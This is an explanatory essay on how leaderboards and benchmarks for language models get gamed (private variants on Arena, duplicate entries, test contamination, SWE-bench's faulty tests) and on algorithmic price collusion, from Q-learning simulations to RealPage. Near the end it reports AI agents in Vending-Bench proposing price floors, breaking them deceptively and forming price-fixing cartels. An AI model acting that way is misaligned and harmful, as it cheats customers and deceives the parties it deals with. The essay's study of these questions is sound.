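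The loss is tiny, and Wei and colleagues chose the scores to show that such a loss can happen. In another example, a third platform enters and the platforms start switching models in an endless cycle, which lowers the average score from about 0.215 to 0.210. In their experiments with image generators, by contrast, adding platforms made users better off, though never as well off as a planner could have made them. Adding models increased variety only when the new ones were good at something different. Adding a strong model that closely resembled the existing leader made the platforms' choices more alike.

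Competition between chatbots may not substitute for alignment if they run the same model. Users of two such brands get the same answers from both, and if the model learned to flatter from thumbs-up ratings, both brands will flatter. The platforms could adjust the model in different ways, but each has the same reason to keep its users pleased.

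## Leaderboards and the developers they rank

People who can't judge a chatbot for themselves can look up its rank. The best-known ranking is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Voters want good answers, and Arena's operators want a ranking that people trust. Developers want a high rank because customers, investors and technology companies treat it as evidence of quality (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*). A developer can rise by building a better model, but also by entering many versions of the same one or by training on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

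### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports and online gaming. It gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

Suppose model A beats model B in two votes out of three, and B beats model C equally often. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit both results and imply that A would beat C four times in five, even if the two were never compared. Real votes don't fit any set of strengths exactly, so Arena's software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The published score is the logarithm of the strength, scaled so that a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Hays and colleagues noted that in early 2026 the first-ranked model beat the twentieth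 in only 58% of votes, a lead of about 56 points.

The method works if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, the questions stay comparable over time, and chains of comparisons connect all the models.

### Private variants and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how well Arena met these conditions between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and the study grew out of Cohere's suspicion that Arena showed those models too rarely. The paper discloses this.

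Their best-known finding is that some developers could test several unnamed variants of a model before release and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private variants in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs had none. Singh and colleagues call this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena disputed the paper when it came out. It said it had published information about testing before release since March 2024, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public couldn't use. Arena still offered private testing in early 2026, according to Hays and colleagues.

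Arena also gives developers data, because each vote begins with a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. Developers who serve their own models see every question those models receive, but developers whose models run on someone else's servers may have to request the questions from Arena and receive a fifth of them.

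To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, the copies beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

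Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the ArenaHard answers, and a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model has become better at answering open questions. Some of the gain may be real improvement, since practising on users' questions could well help a model serve them better. The experiment does show that the data are valuable for ranking highly, so the unequal shares matter. One month's questions also help predict the next month's, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025.

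Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models. These included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Retirement can distort a ranking when the questions change. Russian questions rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was excellent at Russian but that Arena retired in 2023 has a score that hardly reflects that skill. Its old results still affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

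### The best of 27 tries

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly the error on Arena. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena this. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them.

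If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the highest of the scores will exceed the true quality by these amounts on average:

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Going from 10 variants to 27 adds less than 5 points, though even that can move a model up a place where scores are close.

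Real variants differ in quality too. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will reflect better quality. Choosing the better product is a legitimate use of testing. The other half is luck, which disappears if Arena counts only votes cast after the model's release. Hays and colleagues therefore regard private testing as harmless in this respect on that condition.

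Singh and colleagues also simulated variants of differing quality, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. In their real test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each provider to about three variants at a time.

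### When copies pay

Fresh votes don't help if a developer openly enters the same model several times, because each copy collects its own public votes. Hays and colleagues proved that this benefits the developer under Arena's current method. In their model, a developer's payoff comes from holding first place in lists that matter to it, such as the list of all models or of all cheap ones. Another copy raises the developer's expected payoff if the model has a real chance of coming first, the developer isn't already sure to win, and there are enough models and enough votes per pair. This is true even when voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

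The proof separates two effects of adding a copy. The copy gives the developer another chance to win, because its votes vary randomly and separately from the original's, and the developer needs only one winner. It also competes with every model in the ranking, including the original, which can move all the scores up or down. Hays and colleagues show that this second effect becomes small as the numbers of models and votes increase, so the extra chance to win outweighs it.

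Suppose ten developers have equally good models. With one entry each, every developer has a 10% chance of first place. If one developer enters five copies, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance. The others have the same incentive, and if all ten enter five copies, each developer's chance returns to 10%. But there are now 1,225 pairs of models to compare instead of 45, so the same total number of votes gives each pair about 1/27 as many as before, which makes the ranking noisier.

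Hays and colleagues simulated the effect using Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026. One extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest in specialised rankings, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average and many models had similar scores. Copies helped much less in the main text ranking and did little for the very best models.

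Arena could try to detect copies, but a developer can disguise one by changing it slightly. Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank that doesn't require detection. Each developer ranks its own models before the votes come in. Arena then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies and ranks the first one higher. If the first scores 1,190 and the second 1,210, the second drops to 1,190. If the first scores 1,210 and the second 1,190, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is the first copy's, so the second copy doesn't give it another chance at a high score. In the simulations, entering copies gained developers almost nothing under this rule. Honest rankings also make the scores more accurate, or at least never increase the largest error.

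Developers don't always have a reason to rank their own models honestly. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and its only hope of first place is in the list of open models. If it ranks the closed model higher and that model happens to do badly in the votes, the open model's score falls too, so the company would do better to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues remove this incentive by applying the correction separately within each list, but the resulting rankings may contradict one another.

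Timing is a harder problem. If developers can add models at any time, they can enter a copy, see how it does, and then enter another ranked above it, until one gets lucky. A simpler change would be to let models share a rank when the votes can't separate them, which Arena didn't do when Hays and colleagues wrote. A lucky copy could still move into a higher group, but luck would no longer decide every place.

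### Tuning for a known test

Many leaderboards use a fixed set of questions instead of votes. Such benchmarks once came with training data that every competitor had to use. Benchmarks for language models usually supply only the test, and developers train on whatever they like. Developers can therefore practise for the test without seeing its questions, for example by training on others in the same format.

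*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models benchmarking as a leader-follower game. The benchmark's designer sets the rules, and developers then decide how much to practise for it. Each model has an underlying quality that the designer can't see, and practice raises the model's score without improving that quality. A developer's payoff is the value of the model's rank minus the cost of practice.

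Suppose model A scores 80 without practice and model B scores 79. Each extra point costs 1, and first place is worth 5. B's developer pays for just enough practice to pass 80. A's developer then goes slightly higher, and the two keep overtaking each other until B's score reaches 84. Going further would cost B's developer more than first place is worth, so it stops paying for practice. A's developer can then stop too, which lets B win again with just over one point of practice. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because a tiny lead is enough to win the whole prize.

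Chen and colleagues proved that the only possible pure equilibrium is one in which no developer practises. If the weakest model is last in equilibrium, its developer has no reason to practise, because practice that doesn't improve its rank is wasted. The next model up is then ahead without practice, so its developer doesn't need to practise either, and the same argument applies to each model above it. This equilibrium exists only if the higher rank is never worth more than the effort of passing the next model. In this equilibrium, the ranking reflects quality. The theorem doesn't cover developers who choose their effort at random, as the clickbait creators did.

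The remedy, called tune-before-test, is for the designer to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Training has diminishing returns, so each further point then costs much more. If A now scores 90 and B scores 88, and each further point costs 10, B's developer would have to spend 20 to win a prize worth 5. Neither developer therefore does any further training for the test, and A stays ahead.

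To see how much common training this might take, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a common-sense test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as the measure of its underlying quality. Without common training, 18 practice steps of eight examples each could change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of common training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change it.

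The figure of 384,668 steps is extrapolated from curves fitted to the training runs, and a small change in a curve's shape could alter it greatly. Nobody has checked it by training a model for that long. The models also belong to one family and had similar earlier training, whereas competing labs use different methods and data. If one lab's practice teaches a trick that the common training doesn't, tune-before-test won't cancel that lab's advantage.

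The theory also assumes that quality can be put on a single scale for each benchmark, that developers know one another's quality, and that closing the gap never gets easier for a weaker model at higher scores. It treats scores as having no random error, so it leaves out the luck that makes copies worthwhile. In practice, the designer would also need permission to train closed models, which their owners may refuse. The procedure measures how good a model is after extra training, but most customers use models without it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may blur this distinction and call it a useful but imperfect tool.

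### How many tests to rig

Some developers may go further and train on the test questions. A leaderboard that combines many tests offers some protection, because a developer has to cheat on several of them to reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. It treats the leaderboard as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Training on a test is then like bribing one voter to move a candidate up the ballot.

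Suppose 22 models take ten tests. The leader comes first on every test and averages 80 points, while a rival comes fifth on every test and averages 76. The rival is 40 points behind in total, so if it scored 60 on one test, it could tie the leader by training on that test and raising its score to 100. Suppose instead that the leaderboard counts how many other models each one beats. The leader beats 21 on each test and the rival 17, so the rival is 40 wins behind. Each time the rival cheats its way to first place on a test, it gains four wins and the leader loses one, which closes the gap by five, so it has to cheat on eight tests to tie.

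Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tests each model would have needed on two real leaderboards, MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). The table gives the median.

| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU subjects, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard tasks, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tests in each pair of models | 29 | 12 |
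| Average share of models beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

Finding the smallest set of tests to cheat on is NP-hard under the last rule, but this offers little protection in practice, because standard software found exact answers for both leaderboards. The calculation assumes that training on a test brings a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tests, so real developers might need to cheat on more tests. But the median describes a typical model, and a model already near the top may need only a few.

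Ranking models by how many others they beat also has a drawback, because a model's rank then depends on which others are on the list. HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford University, used this rule at first but chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason. A leaderboard that makes it harder to cheat on individual tests may therefore become more sensitive to which models developers enter.

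The weights matter for honest developers as well, since they decide what is worth improving. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the worker with two tasks to this choice. In the simplest case, with one test item, its best weight is

*w* · *x* / (*x* + *rs*),

where *w* is the social value of doing better on it, *x* is how readily effort improves the result, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the developer's dislike of risk. If *x* equals *rs*, the item should get half the weight that its social value alone would suggest. Most benchmarks simply count every question equally.

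### Catching up without becoming alike

If all developers aim at the same leaderboard, they might end up with the same model. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looks for signs of this in Arena's scores for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. It compares eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

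Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next model tended to gain an additional 4.8 points there. Some of this could be noise, because a score that was low by chance will usually recover, but Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that noise doesn't explain all of it. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models also shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%.

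Yet the models still differed. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models scored above what their overall strength would predict in every quarter, or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall scores suggested. In Raman and colleagues' theory, such differences persist if each developer finds different skills easy to improve, whereas developers with the same strengths can end up with the same mix of skills. The differences shrank later in the period.

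These data can't show that the leaderboard caused the convergence, since developers also copy one another's methods and compete for the same customers. They can't distinguish better models from models that have learned what Arena's voters like, either. But smaller gaps make each rank less informative and let a developer gain more places from a lucky score.

### A coding test wears out

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a respected test can lose its value. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report or request from an open-source Python project and asks for a change to the code. The project's own tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable version of an earlier benchmark because people had reviewed its tasks. Developers soon reported their models' scores on it with almost every major release.

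In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. The Chinese edition of the announcement, *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量頂尖編碼能力* (2026), reports that OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the record.

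OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the solutions, which are public. This makes the faulty tests a bigger problem because some of them require details that the task never mentions, such as a particular function name, as Ganhotra (2026) explains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. A model that works out its own solution will probably choose another name and fail, while one that remembers the original code will pass. Developers needn't have cheated for this to happen, because code from popular projects is ordinary training material.

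OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. Ganhotra recounts that the best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit found about 30% of those tasks broken. Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard come with a record of how its tasks were checked, what unstated requirements its tests contain and how much may have leaked. Benchmarks would still become less useful over time, but buyers would see it happening.

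### Public or private questions

Keeping the questions secret would make it harder to train on them, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding faulty tasks. People would have to trust whoever runs the test, which is difficult when that company's own models are competing. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for its predecessor. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not disclose what was in the test or any results for other companies' models.

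A compromise is to hide the questions and publish everything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend this in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, as their model. The SAT's questions are secret until the day of the exam, but its owner explains what the exam measures and publishes studies of how well it predicts university grades. Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question and can store it, whereas a pupil forgets most of an exam. An examiner could avoid this only by running the model on independent machines, which would require the developer's permission if the model is closed.

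Secrecy can also change what developers try to improve. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't be relied on to reward skills outside that set. If the examiner draws tasks at random from a hidden collection, a developer has to prepare for anything that might come up. This may even include skills the examiner hasn't thought of, as long as the developer believes they could be on the test. But a lab that correctly guesses that a test will be narrow can still prepare narrowly.

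The benefit also fades with use. A test with more tasks gives a more reliable score but reveals more about what the examiner tends to ask. In a simple version of their model, with *k* tasks per round, *t* rounds and *N* tasks in the world, the upper limit on the harm from this leakage is proportional to *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 10 tasks a round and 1,000 in all, this fraction is 1% after one round, 9% after ten and 50% after a hundred. Developers learn which kinds of question to expect, so replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The examiner has to keep finding skills the test has missed and adding tasks for them.

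## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A seller's profit is what the seller wants to raise, unlike a leaderboard score, which can misstate how good a model is. So when pricing software raises profit by keeping prices high, nobody has gamed a metric. Customers bear the loss, and their only choice is whether to buy. An agreement between competitors to keep prices high is illegal in most countries. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors arrive at high prices without an agreement, and this is generally legal, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out.

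### When high prices last

Suppose two shops sell the same product and set their prices every morning. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a day. A shop that undercuts the other earns 16 that day and leaves the other with 1. If both charge a low price, each earns 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if the shops played it only once, both would charge the low price.

When the game repeats, each shop can respond to what the other did yesterday. Suppose both charge the high price until one of them undercuts, and the low price for ever after. Write δ for the weight a shop gives to the next day, so that 10 tomorrow is worth 10δ today. Keeping the high price is then worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which equals 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 16 today and 4 on every later day, or 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ). The high price is a best response if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying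 both by 1 − δ gives

10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

Shops that set prices daily should meet this condition easily, since an interest rate of 5% a year makes δ about 0.9999.

The punishment doesn't have to last for ever. Undercutting gains a shop 6 once, and each day of low prices then costs it 6, so two days of punishment are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which means a δ of about 0.62 or more. If the other shop takes two days to notice, the cheat earns 16 twice, and the threshold with permanent punishment rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. More sellers also make cheating more tempting, because whoever undercuts takes customers from all the others.

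Charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which outcome to expect. Competition authorities have been fairly relaxed about tacit collusion, partly because people seem to find it extremely difficult without talking to each other, but it might be easier for software.

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs sold similar but not identical products, so a cheaper seller gained customers without winning all of them. Each could charge one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. They couldn't communicate, knew nothing about the market and weren't told to cooperate.

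Both used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, called Q, of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

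new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation),

where α sets how fast it learns. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the round's profit is 10 and the highest estimate in the new row is 110. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.9, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (10 + 99) = 101.35. At first the program picks prices at random. As time passes, it more and more often picks the price with the highest estimate.

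Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of many combinations of learning speed and experimentation. A session ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. By then, the programs earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. In the two-shop example, where competition pays 4 and cooperation 10, earning 85% of the extra profit would mean 9.1 a day.

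High prices alone don't prove collusion, because both programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for one round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round, and then let it return to its own strategy. In the next round the other seller cut its price too. Both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left the seller worse off than if it had kept its price, typically by 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

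After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less in the next round. This makes sense as a punishment, but is hard to explain if the programs were merely drifting back to a resting point. Unlike the shops in the example, none of the programs punished forever. They experimented a lot while learning, so if punishment had been permanent, an accidental undercut would sooner or later have trapped both at low prices.

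Two further checks support the same conclusion. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, only slightly above the 12% that rounding to the nearest available price could produce. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish rivals, also gained little. More competition helped customers somewhat, but the gain was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

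### Slow learning and missed opportunities

The programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle at medium settings. At five minutes a round, that would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm would train its software in a simulation first. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) likewise calls training a program against copies of itself a standard method, useful to firms that don't know which competitors they will face.

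But what a program learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs that had not trained together, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to slightly below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. That still took tens of thousands of rounds, which is a long time for a shop but perhaps not for a market where prices change every second.

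It is also unclear how many firms use such algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and reviews work in which the outcome depends on the algorithm used. In one simple game, a deterministic algorithm always learned to cooperate, while one that kept experimenting at random never did.

A more basic objection is that the high prices come from how the programs learn. Suppose a shop has tried the low price only on days when its rival also happened to charge it. Its table shows a profit of 4 for the low price and 10 for the high one, so it keeps charging the high price and never discovers that undercutting a high-priced rival would earn 16. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied sellers that maximise only today's profit, and let them also calculate what every other price would have earned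 against the rival's actual price. That calculation would reveal the 16 to the shop. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) recounts that prices fell to the competitive level when sellers could do this. It also describes how two learners can keep prices high without any punishment by making the same estimation errors at the same time.

Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in the critique explore differently from programs that experiment at random. The critique's programs start with estimates that are far too high, try each price until its results disappoint, and can stop before finding the best one. Programs that experiment at random, they maintain, learn genuine collusion. Their own 2020 paper includes a run that, like the critique's programs, used inflated starting estimates and no random experiments, and its prices ended up close to the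 monopoly level. Very high prices are therefore, if anything, a reason to suspect that the programs learned badly.

Each explanation can be right for some programs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep prices high through punishment and others under which they do so without it. For the 2020 experiment, the checks with a low δ and with no memory make bad learning an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. Customers pay the same either way, but the cause affects how long high prices would last. A rival with better software could profitably undercut a seller that keeps prices high only because it learned badly, but not one that would retaliate.

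### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2024) proved that prices can be high without either threats or bad learning, so a regulator can't just look for threats and leave the rest to competition. The paper starts with a seller whose algorithm has "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average profit is at least about what the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. This seems a reasonable standard of competence, and many common learning algorithms meet it.

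Suppose a product costs nothing to make, customers will pay up to 10, and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm. Seller B tosses a coin every day to decide whether to charge 4.90 or 10. A's two sensible choices are 4.89, which wins every customer and earns 4.89 a day, and 9.99, which wins only when B charges 10 and earns about 5.00 a day on average. A therefore learns to charge 9.99. B then wins the customers on the days it charges 4.90, and earns 2.45 a day on average. Customers pay about 7.45 on average, while ordinary undercutting would have driven the price down almost to zero.

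B never looks at A's prices, so it can't be threatening A. If B charged 9.98 every day, A would learn to charge 9.97, and B would sell nothing. B does better by committing to a random rule and letting A adapt to it, as the platform did when it committed to a lottery over its interfaces.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices end up well above the competitive level whenever one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other optimises against it, even roughly, so the outcome doesn't depend on a carefully chosen lottery. They also found pairs of algorithms that contain no threats and form a Nash equilibrium when sellers choose algorithms instead of prices.

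### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Firms rarely disclose what software they use, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it. They looked for abrupt changes in a station's pricing habits, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became available.

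Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software just when its market was changing anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted which stations would adopt from decisions at the brand's headquarters, which cover the whole network and have little to do with conditions in one small town.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at fuel stations with a local competitor. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. Assad and colleagues estimated that rise at 28% in a 2020 working paper, which would take a margin of 8 cents a litre to a little over 10.

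This pattern rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the software merely forecast demand better, because a station with no competitor and a lone adopter should then have gained too. But the study's data don't show how the software set prices, so it is unclear whether the programs punished price cuts, missed opportunities to undercut or did something else. Two stations may also have bought from the same vendor. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses this hub-and-spoke possibility, with the vendor as the hub and the stations as the spokes. The data also come from the software's first years, and firms have had a long time to replace it since.

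### Language models as sellers

A seller can get prices from a language model without hundreds of thousands of rounds of training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, then a leading model, in a market much like Calvano's. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, though nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't exchange messages.

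How far prices rose depended on harmless-looking phrases in the instructions. Both versions set the highest long-run profit as the goal. Prices were higher when the instructions included a warning not to do anything that would hurt profitability, and lower when they included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The plans that the models wrote for themselves often included the aim of avoiding a price war. A shopkeeper could write the warning about profitability without intending to collude, and a court would find nothing improper in it.

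Firms can also coordinate on which products they specialise in. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), earlier experiments found that firms run by language models with a memory can divide products among themselves in this way, again without communicating.

More recent models have also agreed on prices openly. Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, has several models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. They can email each other, trade and transfer money. In a July 2026 round, the models knew their competitors were AIs but not which ones, because they all had human pseudonyms, the Japanese site TechFeed reports. All of them bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

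Sol's move is the one that the shop example predicts when nothing enforces the deal. Suppose the three machines together sell 300 bottles a day and the cheapest gets every customer. Keeping the agreement earns Sol 100 × $0.65 = $65, and breaking it earns 300 × $0.64 = $192 until the others react. Sol finished first with about $7,400. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 about $3,200. (The $11,182 that some reports give for Opus 5 comes from a separate test in which it had no competitors.)

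Anthropic's Fable 5 went further in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. The simulations have no courts or fines, and a model that suspects this may behave differently when it runs a real shop. Still, an emailed proposal for a price floor is far easier to prosecute than anything Calvano's programs did, because it leaves a written record of an agreement.

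### One adviser for many landlords

Sellers can also end up with coordinated prices by taking advice from the same source. RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents to apartment owners. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The department sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information and to align their pricing.

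Sharing confidential data speeds up the detection of undercutting, which also mattered to the two shops. A landlord who secretly offers a free month to fill empty flats is undercutting rivals, but advertised rents don't reveal it. If everyone's signed leases feed one system, the discount soon shows up in the data behind competitors' recommendations. Landlords who expect rivals to follow the same recommendations also have less reason to fear losing tenants when they raise rents.

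The department also objected to the software's guardrails, which were rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents up. For example, a guardrail might let a recommended rent rise by up to 3% a month but fall by no more than 1%. If the model called for three increases of 3% and three cuts of 3%, the rent would end up 6% higher, whereas equal limits would leave it almost unchanged.

Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to calculate rents, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on rent increases must match those on decreases, landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A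 judge in North Carolina approved the terms in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny wrongdoing. Neither settlement required a court to decide whether the software raised rents. A separate case by the District of Columbia no longer has its March 2027 trial date, so a court may not decide that question for a long time.

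Several states have written their own rules. Only those that restrict the use of competitors' data concern collusion. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, separates these from rules on "surveillance pricing", which uses personal data to set a price for each customer.

| State | Where it applies | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Residential rents | Software that sets rents for competing landlords | In effect since December 15, 2025, but a court has blocked part of it |
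| California | All industries | Shared algorithms that use competitors' data, if part of an anticompetitive agreement or if someone coerces others to adopt the price | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Residential rents | Software that uses competitors' nonpublic data to advise on rents or vacancies | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Residential rents | Coordinating rents, including by algorithm | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |

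Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) describes New York's law as the first state ban on algorithmic rent-setting. RealPage challenged the law, arguing that the US constitution protects rent recommendations as speech. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan found the company "marginally" likely to win on this point and blocked enforcement until the case is decided. The state's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, which RealPage opposes. If RealPage's argument succeeds, similar laws elsewhere will probably face the same challenge.

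### Data bans, audits and market rules

A ban on sharing data removes the quickest way to detect a secret discount, but it doesn't stop sellers from watching each other's public prices, which is all that Calvano's programs did. RealPage may still use public data, and the law firm Taft tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can carry on mostly as before. Old training data are also a weaker safeguard than they may seem. If the two shops set prices monthly and took a year to notice a price cut, the threshold for δ would rise from 0.5 to 0.94, and a patient shop's δ would still be above it.

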